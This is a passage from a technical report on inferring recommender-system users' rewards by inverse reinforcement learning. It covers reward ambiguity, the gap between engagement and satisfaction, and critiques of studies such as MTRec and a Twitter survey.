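Even an endless log from a user who followed the choice model exactly would fit many different rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls the reward *partially identifiable* in this case, and works out which rewards each kind of data fails to tell apart. The main sources of ambiguity in a recommender's log are the units of the reward, its timing within a session, items the user never saw, and mistakes in the user's choices.

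### Constants and scale

Under the choice model, clicks do not determine the zero point or the scale of the rewards. On page one of the woman's session, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 with $\eta = 1$ give the same click probabilities as 4, 2, 0 and 0 with $\eta = 0.5$, or −3, −4, −5 and −5 with $\eta = 1$.

All three versions rank the options in the same order, so a recommender serving one person can use any of them. The scale matters when a recommender has to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Suppose two flatmates share a television and the app can suggest one video for the evening. If we assume $\eta = 1$ for both, we infer from their logs that one prefers cooking to football by 2 and the other prefers football to cooking by 1, so the app should suggest cooking. But the second flatmate's log would look the same if he were a careless clicker with $\eta = 0.25$ who preferred football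 by 4. In that case, the app should suggest football.

The constant matters for judging whether the app does its users any good. In the version with negative rewards, everything on page one was bad for the woman, including clicking nothing. The usual reward of zero for "no click" avoids this reading, but it is only a convention. Her decision to stay is some evidence, but only that she preferred the app to whatever else she would have done that evening.

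We can infer how strongly a user prefers one item to another from a log only because people are inconsistent. A user who always clicks bread over football might prefer it by a wide or narrow margin, but occasional clicks on football show how close the two are. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about people who compare pairs of trajectories, and warn that the inference relies heavily on the noise having the form the model assumes.

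### Potential shaping

*Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, changes rewards without changing optimal behaviour. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, which is zero once the session has ended. The new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Take the earlier choice between a funny clip, which led to a dull page, and part one of a baking course, which led to a page offering part two. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potential be 2 for the page with part two and 0 everywhere else:

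| Choice | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Funny clip | 1 | 1 |
| Part one of the course | 0 | 1.8 |
| Part two of the course | 3 | 1 |
| Leaving instead of part two | 0 | −2 |

The second column adds 0.9 × 2 to the reward for part one and subtracts 2 from the reward for each option on the following page. In both columns, watching the whole course is worth 2.7, and watching part one and then leaving is worth 0. The viewer therefore starts the course about three times in four with either set of rewards, and her chance of finishing it is also the same in both. But in the first column she gets nothing from part one and watches it for the sake of part two, whereas in the second she likes part one better than the clip.

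Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much freedom this leaves. Assign any value $v(s)$ to each state, and exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed choice probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$:

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\eta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

The example has three pages with two options each, so there are six unknown rewards. The log provides only three independent probabilities, since the two on each page must add up to 1. That leaves three numbers undetermined, one for each page.

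Methods that treat every page separately, like the adversarial user model, remove this freedom by assuming that users don't look ahead. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly make the same assumption.

### What a second environment adds

Changing what follows each choice can separate the two columns, but collecting more sessions of the same kind cannot. Suppose the platform announces that it has withdrawn part two, so that part one now leads to the same dull page as the clip. The two choices then differ only in their immediate rewards. Viewers will choose the clip 73% of the time if part one is worth 0, and 31% of the time if it is worth 1.8.

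Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two agents share a reward function but face different transition probabilities or discount the future at different rates, their choices together determine the reward up to a single constant, provided the two decision problems differ enough. In the example, observing a viewer who cares only about the current page would provide the same evidence as withdrawing part two.

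One environment can be enough to determine the reward if sessions have a fixed length. A viewer with time for only one more video ignores what it leads to, so her last choices reveal her immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is then unique up to a constant if it does not change during the session, the user can reach every state, and her actions have sufficiently varied effects. The analyst must also know when the session ends and what the ending is worth to the user. These conditions might hold for a commuter watching on a twenty-minute train ride, but few platforms know when a user's session will end.

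These theorems require data that a recommender rarely has. Users have to know that the environment has changed, because a viewer who still expects part two will choose as before. The agents also have to share a reward function, which two different users rarely do. A company could follow the same person before and after a redesign, but it would have to assume that her tastes stayed the same.

Some changes to the environment don't help determine the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that two environments are not enough to identify the reward if shaping with one potential in the first and another in the second gives the same result. For example, if the platform changed only what comes after the dull page, part one would still lead to part two, and the two columns would still predict the same choices.

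Small changes are almost as unhelpful, because small errors in the observed choices then cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose two viewers with identical tastes have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, and start the course 75.4% and 70.8% of the time. With about 1,800 choices, the first figure has a margin of error of two percentage points. An error of that size moves the inferred reward gap between the clip and part one by nearly 0.9, when the true gap is 1.

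### Items the user never saw

Skalse and colleagues find that when the data are trajectories, the reward can take any value for transitions the user could never reach. The woman's three pages did not include the documentary about glaciers, so her log is equally probable whether the documentary's reward is 10 or −10.

Recommenders fill such gaps by describing items with features. This works when the log covers the relevant features. But if the reward has a weight for documentaries and the log contains none, that weight is multiplied by zero on every page. Its final value then comes from the training method, which often pulls unsupported weights towards zero, so we can't tell from an estimate of zero whether the user likes documentaries.

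Many logs also omit the items that users saw and ignored. Suppose a platform showed a bread video 1,000 times and got 600 clicks, and showed the glacier documentary 100 times and got 75. A record of clicks alone makes the bread video look eight times as attractive. If the log also records each display, and "no click" is the only alternative, the choice model gives the bread video a reward of $\log(600/400) = 0.41$ and the documentary a higher reward of $\log(75/25) = 1.10$.

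Even the complete record may be misleading, because the old recommender chose who saw each item. If it showed the documentary only to people who had already watched several nature films, we can infer little about everybody else from their 75%. Showing some items at random, as Taobao did, solves this problem.

### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity about the reward as harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand. It is harmless for predicting clicks on familiar pages, because all the rewards that fit a log predict the same clicks there. A high score for click prediction is therefore no evidence that a method has found the right reward.

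Choosing new pages is different because the recommender is the user's environment, whereas in robotics an apprentice often acts in much the same environment as the expert. When a company infers a user's reward and builds a new recommender to maximise it, the new recommender changes what follows each click. Rewards that explained the old log equally well can then lead to different predictions.

The disagreement can be unlimited if the reward depends on the next page as well as the current one. Suppose clicking on a creator's profile leads to tutorials half the time and adverts the other half. The woman doesn't know which she will get when she clicks, so her decision depends only on the average. She would click equally often if both outcomes were worth 1, if tutorials were worth 3 and adverts −1, or the reverse. A new recommender that always led to adverts could give her 1, −1 or 3 per click.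 Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, we can find a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives any answer we choose. Limiting the reward to the current page and action removes this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity due to shaping.

### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows how users turn rewards into choices. Without that assumption, the situation is much worse. Suppose a man sees a gossip video and a news report side by side every morning and picks the gossip 80% of the time. Let the news have a reward of 0. Here are four explanations of his behaviour:

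| How he chooses | Reward of gossip | Probability of gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\eta = 1$ | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Softmax, $\eta = -1$, so he tends to pick what he likes less | −1.39 | 0.80 |
| Softmax, $\eta = 1$, but a lurid thumbnail adds 2 to gossip's score | −0.61 | 0.80 |
| He picks gossip 80% of the time whatever the rewards | 0 | 0.80 |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term *planner* for the rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour. It supposes that an analyst knows the person's behaviour perfectly and wants to split it into a planner and a reward. Without restrictions on the planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help, since the person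 may make different mistakes in each.

Scientists usually deal with such excess freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that this preference does not solve the problem. Given the simplest pair that produces the behaviour, a few more lines of code can turn the behaviour into an absurd pair. One such pair combines a planner that always outputs exactly this behaviour with a reward of zero. Another combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does. These pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one, as is the pair made by reversing the signs of the simplest pair's planner and reward. The argument assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly, which ordinary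 languages can.

The argument also requires that the explanation people would accept as a fair account of someone's goals and biases be considerably longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and support this with examples. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include thousands of details like this. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and change their own minds about it.

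This conjecture is the weakest step. An account of human goals and biases may be very long, but the shortest program that produces the behaviour may be just as long. If people's brains work with something like goals and biases, the shortest program might too. The reasoning also seems to prove too much. A physicist could "explain" every event with an empty universe and a law that lists the events, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

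The comparison with physics holds only for prediction. Simplicity helps to predict clicks as it helps to predict physical events, and new observations can check both kinds of prediction. But no future click can check how a model separates a user's goals from their mistakes. The reversed pair is also a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. The shortest program would probably omit the two minus signs, but a difference of a few symbols is a poor basis for deciding whether a user wants more gossip.

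Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. They don't think the problem is hopeless, since people judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. The IRL methods in this report already make a strong assumption of this kind. They use a softmax with positive $\eta$, which implies that the more often people choose something over the alternatives, the more they want it. This sensibly excludes the second and fourth explanations of the man's mornings, but it also excludes the thumbnail explanation, which is much harder to dismiss.

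### Testing whether any utility function fits

Most IRL methods assume that users have a reward function and go straight to estimating it. In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) first asked whether any utility function (the economists' term for a reward function) could explain their data, which covered about 140,000 YouTube videos published by 25,000 channels between 2007 and 2015.

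The agents in this study are groups of users. In the main analysis, each agent is everyone who responds to videos in one of YouTube's 18 categories. The state is whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The action is the group's response after two days, one of six combinations of the number of comments (under 100, or 100 and above) and the balance of likes and dislikes (negative, neutral or positive).

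Hoiles and colleagues allow for a kind of imperfection that economists call *rational inattention*. Finding out about the state takes effort, and the agent chooses how much attention to pay by weighing that cost against the benefit of a better decision. The behaviour has to meet two conditions:

- No other action would have been better, given what the agent knew. If 90% of the videos with heavy commenting are popular, then heavy commenting must be at least as good as the other five responses to a video with a 90% chance of being popular.
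- No exchange of attention strategies between categories would raise their combined utility. If music fans paid attention the way sports fans do, and vice versa, the total must not go up.

Hoiles and colleagues tested the categories in pairs. When they allowed attention to have any cost, 10 of the 18 categories passed, accounting for 45 of the 153 possible pairs and about 90% of the videos. They then required the cost to be proportional to Shannon mutual information, a standard measure of how much the agent's signal reveals about the state. According to their table, only 2 pairs passed this stricter test, but the two categories it lists make one pair.

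Passing the test shows that at least one utility function is consistent with a group's behaviour. This would be informative if the test were hard to pass, but it seems to be fairly easy. When Hoiles and colleagues dropped the second condition, all 18 categories passed. With both conditions, the failing pairs needed an average relaxation of only 0.0012, relative to the size of the utilities, and the passing pairs had an average margin of 0.007. Hoiles and colleagues infer that commenting in every category is approximately rational. An equally good interpretation is that the test barely distinguishes between the categories.

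The printed conditions are weak inequalities, so a constant utility function satisfies them for any data, just as a reward of zero makes every policy optimal. Some categories failed the conditions, so the program that produced the results must have excluded this solution somehow.

A group can also appear to have a preference that none of its members has. Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. But if one viewer in 200 comments on every video they watch, a video with 50,000 views gets 250 comments and one with 5,000 gets 25, without anyone preferring popular videos. Their fitted curve suggests that individual viewers are less likely to comment on popular videos. It predicts about 10 comments for 1,000 views, or 1%, and about 580 for 100,000 views, or 0.6%.

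Finally, Hoiles and colleagues estimated utility functions from 80% of the data and compared each group's preferred response with the other 20%. They report 83% accuracy, which means that the model correctly predicted whether comment volume was high or low in 15 of 18 cases (nine passing categories at two levels of popularity). Predicting high volume for popular videos and low volume for the rest would have been right in 16. The model got the exact response right in 5 cases, all for popular videos. The response counted as correct in each case was the one that most strongly indicated the video's popularity, which need not be the most common one.

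The study's results are therefore weak evidence that YouTube users maximise anything. Testing for this is still better than assuming it, because the test can come out negative.

### Users who are still finding out what they like

A user may have a reward function but not know it yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film viewer whose tastes are fixed, but who finds out how much she likes each film after watching it. A *predictor* tries to infer her tastes from her choices alone, without ever observing how much she liked a film. The paper considers two models of how she learns.

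In the first, she is a *no-regret learner*. Her regret is the difference between the total reward she would have got by always choosing the best option and the total she got. "No regret" means that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, though she may make many mistakes along the way. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total regret after $T$ choices is at most $\sqrt{T}$. If a predictor always guesses that her favourite is the option she chose last, it will lose at most $1 + \sqrt{T}$ in total by acting on its guesses. This bound is 0.11 per choice after 100 choices and about 0.01 after 10,000.

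The predictor learns her favourite but may learn nothing else. If she watches only thrillers, she has no regret whether she loves thrillers and hates everything else or likes all films equally. No method can tell these cases apart, so the error in the full set of rewards can remain large indefinitely. This guarantee therefore doesn't help a service decide what to offer when it runs out of thrillers.

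In the second model, she chooses by a softmax over her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the truth over time. Her occasional choices of less attractive films now provide information about her rewards. The predictor converts the frequencies of her past choices into rewards, as in the example of 1,000 visits to page one. If her total error grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the predictor's average error also shrinks towards zero. Her early experiments distort the predictor's estimates less as later choices outnumber them.

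| What the predictor wants to know | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| Her favourite option | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| Her softmax choice probabilities | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The reward of every option | Impossible in general | Guaranteed once she has tried every option |

The guarantee in the bottom row is the most useful for a recommender, but its conditions are hard to meet. The predictor must know $\eta$, and the count of choices starts only once the user has tried every option, which nobody does with a catalogue of thousands. The error bound also divides by the probability of the least popular option. For the four options on page one, with $\eta = 1$ and 95% confidence, the bound falls below 1 only after about 17,000 choices, even if she knew her tastes from the start. This is a worst case, so real errors would usually be much smaller. The conjectured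 bounds in the same column do not divide by this probability.

The model also lets her try any option whenever she likes. On a real film service, the recommender controls much of what she can try. If it stops showing her comedies after she dislikes the first two, she may never find out that she would have enjoyed most of the others. Her log will then look like that of someone who knows she hates comedy.

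## Inferred reward and the user's satisfaction

Even if we could infer a user's reward from her viewing log without ambiguity, we would not know whether she was glad to have watched what she did. The reward summarises her choices, and people often regret their choices.

### Behaviour, reward, satisfaction and endorsement

*Behaviour* is what the user does, and the *inferred reward* is the function that makes this behaviour look purposeful. *Satisfaction* is how the user judges an experience, and finding it out usually requires asking. *Endorsement* is what the user approves of on reflection, including how much of something they want in their life.

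What users click on, what they enjoy, and what they are later glad they watched or read can all differ. One user clicks a headline that promises a film star's shocking secret and finds no secret in the story. Another enjoys short videos in bed but wishes every morning that he had stopped an hour earlier.

| | Clickbait headline | Late-night scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Clicks | Watches 40 videos |
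| Inferred reward | High for clicking | High for continuing |
| Satisfaction | Low | High for most of the videos |
| Endorsement | Wants fewer such headlines | Wants to stop after ten videos |

A survey after each item would catch the problem with the headline but not the one with the scrolling, because the man would truthfully give most of the videos four stars. People can also endorse what they did not enjoy. Someone may find a documentary about a famine miserable to watch and still want the app to suggest more like it.

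*Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, analyses cases like the scroller's through *second-order desires*, or desires about one's own desires. It argues that recommenders frustrate these desires by design because they rely on behaviour, which is a poor guide to them. It builds on Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that nobody can reliably infer a person's preferences from actions alone. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with *considered* ones, meaning the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. With better information, the woman would have avoided the headline, and with more self-control, the man would have gone to sleep.

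Some economists would reject the distinction between inferred reward and satisfaction. They hold that preferences only redescribe behaviour, so a reward that fits a user's choices cannot be wrong about her. Dietrich and List (2012) call this view behaviourism in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real but unobserved, like electrons. Anyone who claims to recover users' "real preferences" from clicks needs mentalism too, and has to accept that the claim could be false.

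### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model that fits the scroller well. Each user in the model consists of two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2", and system 2's preferences are treated as the user's own. The platform aims to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

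The user consumes items one at a time. Each item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average to system 2 while system 2 still wants to continue. Consuming an item means forgoing $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability $q$; otherwise it gets nothing from any further items. Each item also has a probability $p$ of appealing to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one whatever system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the *moreishness* of the content, as with crisps.

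System 2 wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and system 1 then prolongs the session by another $p/(1-p)$. The average session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

System 2 knows about system 1 and keeps the user away from the app altogether if $S$ would be negative. Let $\bar{v} = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, so that system 2 always wants five items:

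| Moreishness $p$ | Items consumed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, sessions grow longer and the user benefits less from them. In the last row, a visit would last 24 items and have a net benefit of −9, so the user quits. The platform observes only engagement, which rises steadily and then collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this pattern to a person going "cold turkey".

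Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If the platform leaves $p$ at zero and makes its content interesting for longer, raising $q$ from 0.8 to 0.89, sessions also last nine items, but the net benefit is 18 instead of 6. The platform cannot distinguish the two cases from session length alone.

Inverse reinforcement learning would not distinguish them either if it modelled the user as a single decision-maker. Suppose an analyst treats every item as a softmax choice between continuing and leaving, and fixes the reward of leaving at zero. When sessions last five items, users continue four times for each time they leave, so the inferred reward of continuing is $\log 4$, or 1.39. When sessions last 14 items, the inferred reward is $\log 13$, or 2.56. It nearly doubles even though the net benefit falls from 10 to 1.

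Moreishness can be good for the user in this model, because content that appeals to system 1 may also please system 2. If the value of an item is $3 + p$ instead of 3, the net benefit peaks at 11.5 when $p = 0.55$. A platform that maximised engagement would still go too far, to $p = 0.94$, where sessions last about 20 items and the net benefit is zero. Engagement can also be misleading when system 1 plays no part, for example when a platform replaces one short instructional video with a long series that teaches the same thing.

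Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using surveys to find out which situation a platform is in. With $p = 0.9$ in the first example, the average net benefit would be 2 for one-item sessions, 3.7 for nine items, 0.7 for twenty and −5.7 for thirty. A platform that found this pattern in its survey answers could conclude that its content was valuable but hard to stop consuming. It could also ask people how long they had meant to stay, but minimising the time they stayed beyond that would be a poor objective, since this excess is also zero for people who never open the app.

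*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019), by Alexander Peysakhovich, considers IRL with a dual-system model instead of the usual rational actor. Such a method could in principle assign a low reward to the scroller's extra thirty videos. But someone has to specify which behaviour comes from which system, and counting only system 2's preferences is a normative assumption of the sort that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. That assumption seems right for the scroller, but less obviously right for someone who, on reflection, thinks all fun is a waste of time.

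### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (2023), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Raghavan and the economist Jens Ludwig, extends the argument to most algorithms that learn from human behaviour. They compare clicks to sonar data. A submarine's sonar records how long sound takes to return, and those times are useless until somebody uses the physics of sound in water to convert them into distances. They argue that clicks need interpretation too, although they look as if they don't. The goal is to learn about a mental state, such as a preference, but more clicks only improve the prediction of clicks. Inferring the mental state requires a psychological theory of how mental states produce behaviour.

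Their best evidence is an audit of Facebook. In the United States, its main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users, even after the auditors controlled for interest in the content. When asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts from their own group and the other group about equally. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more carefully, did not show the same bias. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The feed had apparently learned from quick, automatic reactions that users would not have endorsed.

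Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Reading an article to the end takes more deliberation than clicking on it, so a large gap between clicks and completed reads is a warning sign. They also suggest surveying a small sample of users to learn how behaviour relates to satisfaction, then applying the result to all users. They concede that no formal technique yet combines psychology and machine learning in the way they want, but argue that partial success is still useful. For example, search engines already correct for people's habit of clicking the top result, without modelling much else about the searcher.

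One objection is that users may have no definite preferences to recover. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2015) raised it against behavioural economists who try to strip the errors out of people's choices. These economists picture a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They use psychology only to describe the shell, and nobody explains how the inner agent forms its preferences or why it should be rational. Kleinberg and Mullainathan partly anticipate the objection. They define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and write in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

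The objection has more force for some preferences than for others. The scroller has a view about his bedtime, and anyone can ask him for it. But he may have no view about a genre he has never encountered, in which case deliberation would not reveal one. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) points out that users often don't know the catalogue well enough to have fully formed preferences, and may construct them while using the system.

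*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes algorithms that act as "thought partners" and help people reach a *reflective equilibrium*, the philosophers' term for a settled view that survives comparison with one's other judgements. Users then decide what they endorse, instead of the system inferring it. This seems a better answer to the critics, but it takes more effort than most people will spend on choosing a video.

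### A mental reward learned from clicks

*MTRec*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is the most direct attempt to use IRL to infer users' satisfaction. Its name stands for "mental reward", a user's private feeling after each response to a recommendation. It assumes that users act to maximise their total mental reward and that mental rewards influence what they do next. For example, someone upset by a news story will avoid similar stories.

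The user is the decision-maker, and she responds to one item at a time, for example with a click or a skip. The method learns a function $Q(s,a)$, which determines both her choice probabilities and her rewards through the soft value equations, and so avoids training a discriminator. Leaving aside the distribution of rewards for now, the objective is

$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] - \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s'))^2\big]$$

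where $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of $Q$. (The paper leaves $\gamma$ out of the second term, apparently by oversight.) The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the choice model gives to the user's actual response, so maximising it alone would be ordinary maximum likelihood. The second term penalises the square of the inferred reward.

The penalty also determines which rewards are chosen among those that fit the log equally well. If a user clicks the last item of a session 80% of the time, the likelihood is maximised by any pair of rewards in which clicking exceeds skipping by 1.39. With the setting that *MTRec* uses, $\alpha = 0.5$, the solution is about 0.15 for clicking and −0.60 for skipping. The penalty on large rewards, rather than the user's feelings, determines where zero lies.

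The same item may please a user one day and annoy her the next, so the method is designed to learn a distribution of rewards for each response. Its network outputs ten numbers per response instead of one, and their average serves as $Q$. The ten numbers are meant to be *quantiles*. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the variable falls below 90% of the time. *Quantile regression* estimates quantiles using a lopsided penalty called the *pinball loss*. For the 0.9 quantile, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the estimate adds 0.9 to the penalty, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.1. The average penalty is smallest when 90% of outcomes are below the estimate. The researchers call the combined method *quantile regression inverse Q-learning*.

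This only works if the errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative. In the paper's printed algorithm they never change sign, because one error is the logarithm of a probability, which is always negative, and the other is a square. The pinball loss then only gives the two terms of the objective different weights. With the usual ten levels, from 0.05 to 0.95, the lowest output fits the clicks with almost no penalty on the reward, and the highest gives the penalty 19 times the weight of the clicks. The spread between the ten outputs would therefore reflect how heavily each one was penalised, not how much the user's feelings vary. The researchers' program may differ from the printed algorithm, but no program could have recovered that variation from the log, because in this model the user's choices depend only on the average.

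The last step uses the mental reward to train a recommender. Let $F$ be the recommender's estimate of the probability that the user will click the item. An *alignment loss* joins the usual loss for predicting clicks:

$$L = L_{\text{click}} - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[r(s,\text{click})\,F + r(s,\text{skip})\,(1 - F)\big]$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets the influence of the mental reward. The new term raises $F$ if clicking has the higher inferred reward, as in the example above, and lowers it if skipping does, even when the user clicked. In principle, this could let the method discount a click that the user regretted.

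Clickbait shows why inferred reward may not match the user's satisfaction. The inferred reward of a click is $Q(s,\text{click}) - \gamma V(s')$, where $Q(s,\text{click})$ depends on how often users click in that situation. Suppose they click a type of headline half the time, so that clicking and skipping have the same $Q$. The story disappoints them, so the value of the next page, $V(s')$, is 0.5 after a click and 1.5 after a skip. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the inferred reward is 0.9 higher for clicking than for skipping. This is because the method assumes that users foresaw the disappointment and clicked anyway, so the click itself must have been rewarding enough to make up for it. If users later skip similar headlines, the inferred reward of clicking those headlines will fall, but any recommender that takes account of a user's history can learn from skips.

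### Gains in engagement

The researchers first tested the method on Amazon reviews of books and electronics, adding the mental reward to eight existing recommendation models. They report two measures. *AUC* is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. *NCIS* is meant to approximate performance with live users, and is high when a model gives a high probability to long sequences of interactions. These are the averages over the eight models:

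| Training | AUC, electronics | AUC, books | NCIS, electronics | NCIS, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.73 | 2.40 |
| With an ordinary IRL reward | 0.849 | 0.872 | 0.89 | 3.41 |
| With the distributional reward | 0.849 | 0.875 | 0.92 | 3.49 |

The distributional reward improved every model on every measure, but the ordinary reward alone produced more than 80% of the average gain in NCIS, so the distribution added fairly little.

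None of these numbers measures satisfaction. The task was to predict whether a user would write a review, and a furious review counted as a positive response just as a delighted one did. The researchers write that evaluating the mental reward directly is almost impossible because nobody has labelled users' feelings. But Amazon reviewers give star ratings, and the researchers could have run a simple test by comparing the inferred rewards with those ratings.

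In Virtual Taobao, the simulated shop described earlier, the researchers collected 100,000 sessions with an average click-through rate (clicks divided by items shown) above 0.5. They learned a mental reward from these sessions and added a fifth of it to the simulator's own reward.

| Algorithm | CTR without mental reward | CTR with mental reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 0.71 | 0.91 |

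The choice of sessions helps to explain these large gains. Suppose that customers click 60% of items in half of their sessions and 20% in the other half. They click 40% of items overall, so a simple logit model gives clicking a reward of −0.41 relative to skipping. If we keep only the sessions with a high CTR, the reward becomes +0.41. This selection removes much of the evidence of what customers dislike, and the resulting reward favours clicks, which are also what the test counts. In addition, the simulated customers only imitate behaviour and have no satisfaction for a method to infer.

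In the third test, the researchers added the alignment loss to a live click-prediction model on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. Over seven days, average viewing time rose by about 7%. This is the best evidence for *MTRec*, because the users were real and the original model had not been trained on viewing time. People who click a misleading title and leave after three seconds add little viewing time, so the method may have learned to avoid some bad clicks.

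The researchers conclude that recommendation quality improved. But in the two-selves model, viewing time can rise while the user becomes worse off. In the earlier example, raising moreishness from 0.9 to 0.91 lengthens the average session from 14 items to 15, which is also 7%, and reduces the user's net benefit from 1 to zero. Better content could produce the same increase. A week is probably too short to see whether people start to quit, and the researchers did not survey users. A gain in engagement can validate a claim about satisfaction only if we already know that the two rise and fall together on that platform, which is the assumption *MTRec* set out to avoid.

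The researchers also found that a fair share of users' actual choices had low inferred rewards. They take this as a sign that behaviour differs from real preferences, which would indirectly support the model. But a softmax model produces such cases automatically. The user who clicks 80% of the time also skips 20% of the time, and each skip gets a reward of −0.60, compared with 0.15 for a click. She may not regret any of these skips. Errors in the estimates would produce more low values. To support the model, the researchers would have to show that users were unhappy with the low-reward choices in particular.

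They also found that in the book data, where each step is a review, the average mental reward declined over a user's first ten steps. They suggest that people tire as they go on, but this explanation seems unlikely because people may write ten book reviews over several years. The researchers acknowledge that they lack a systematic way to evaluate the mental reward, and plan large studies with human participants.

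### Asking people about their tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did ask. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for a study that later appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all of them in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

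| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Participants only slightly preferred its selection overall, and for politics they preferred the plain list of recent tweets. A ranking that increased engagement on a real platform therefore selected political tweets that users liked less, which is the direction that Kleinberg and colleagues would predict.

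The study tested a ranking that combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement using hand-set weights, not a reward inferred by IRL. A reward inferred from the same clicks and replies would have the same problem, though. The question about wanting similar tweets also measures something between satisfaction and endorsement. It might detect the problem in the clickbait headline example, but it would not detect the one in the scroller example, because it does not cover how many tweets people want.

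The study also gives some reason to doubt that people choose better when they deliberate. Milli and colleagues built a third list from the tweets that each person had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's list, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's list. In the Facebook result on race and religion, by contrast, people's stated preferences reduced the bias. Many people may endorse political partisanship on reflection.

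Milli and colleagues note as limitations that their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, that answering questions about twenty tweets is tiring, and that the third list could draw only on those twenty. Half of the twenty came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from.

### Whether people come back

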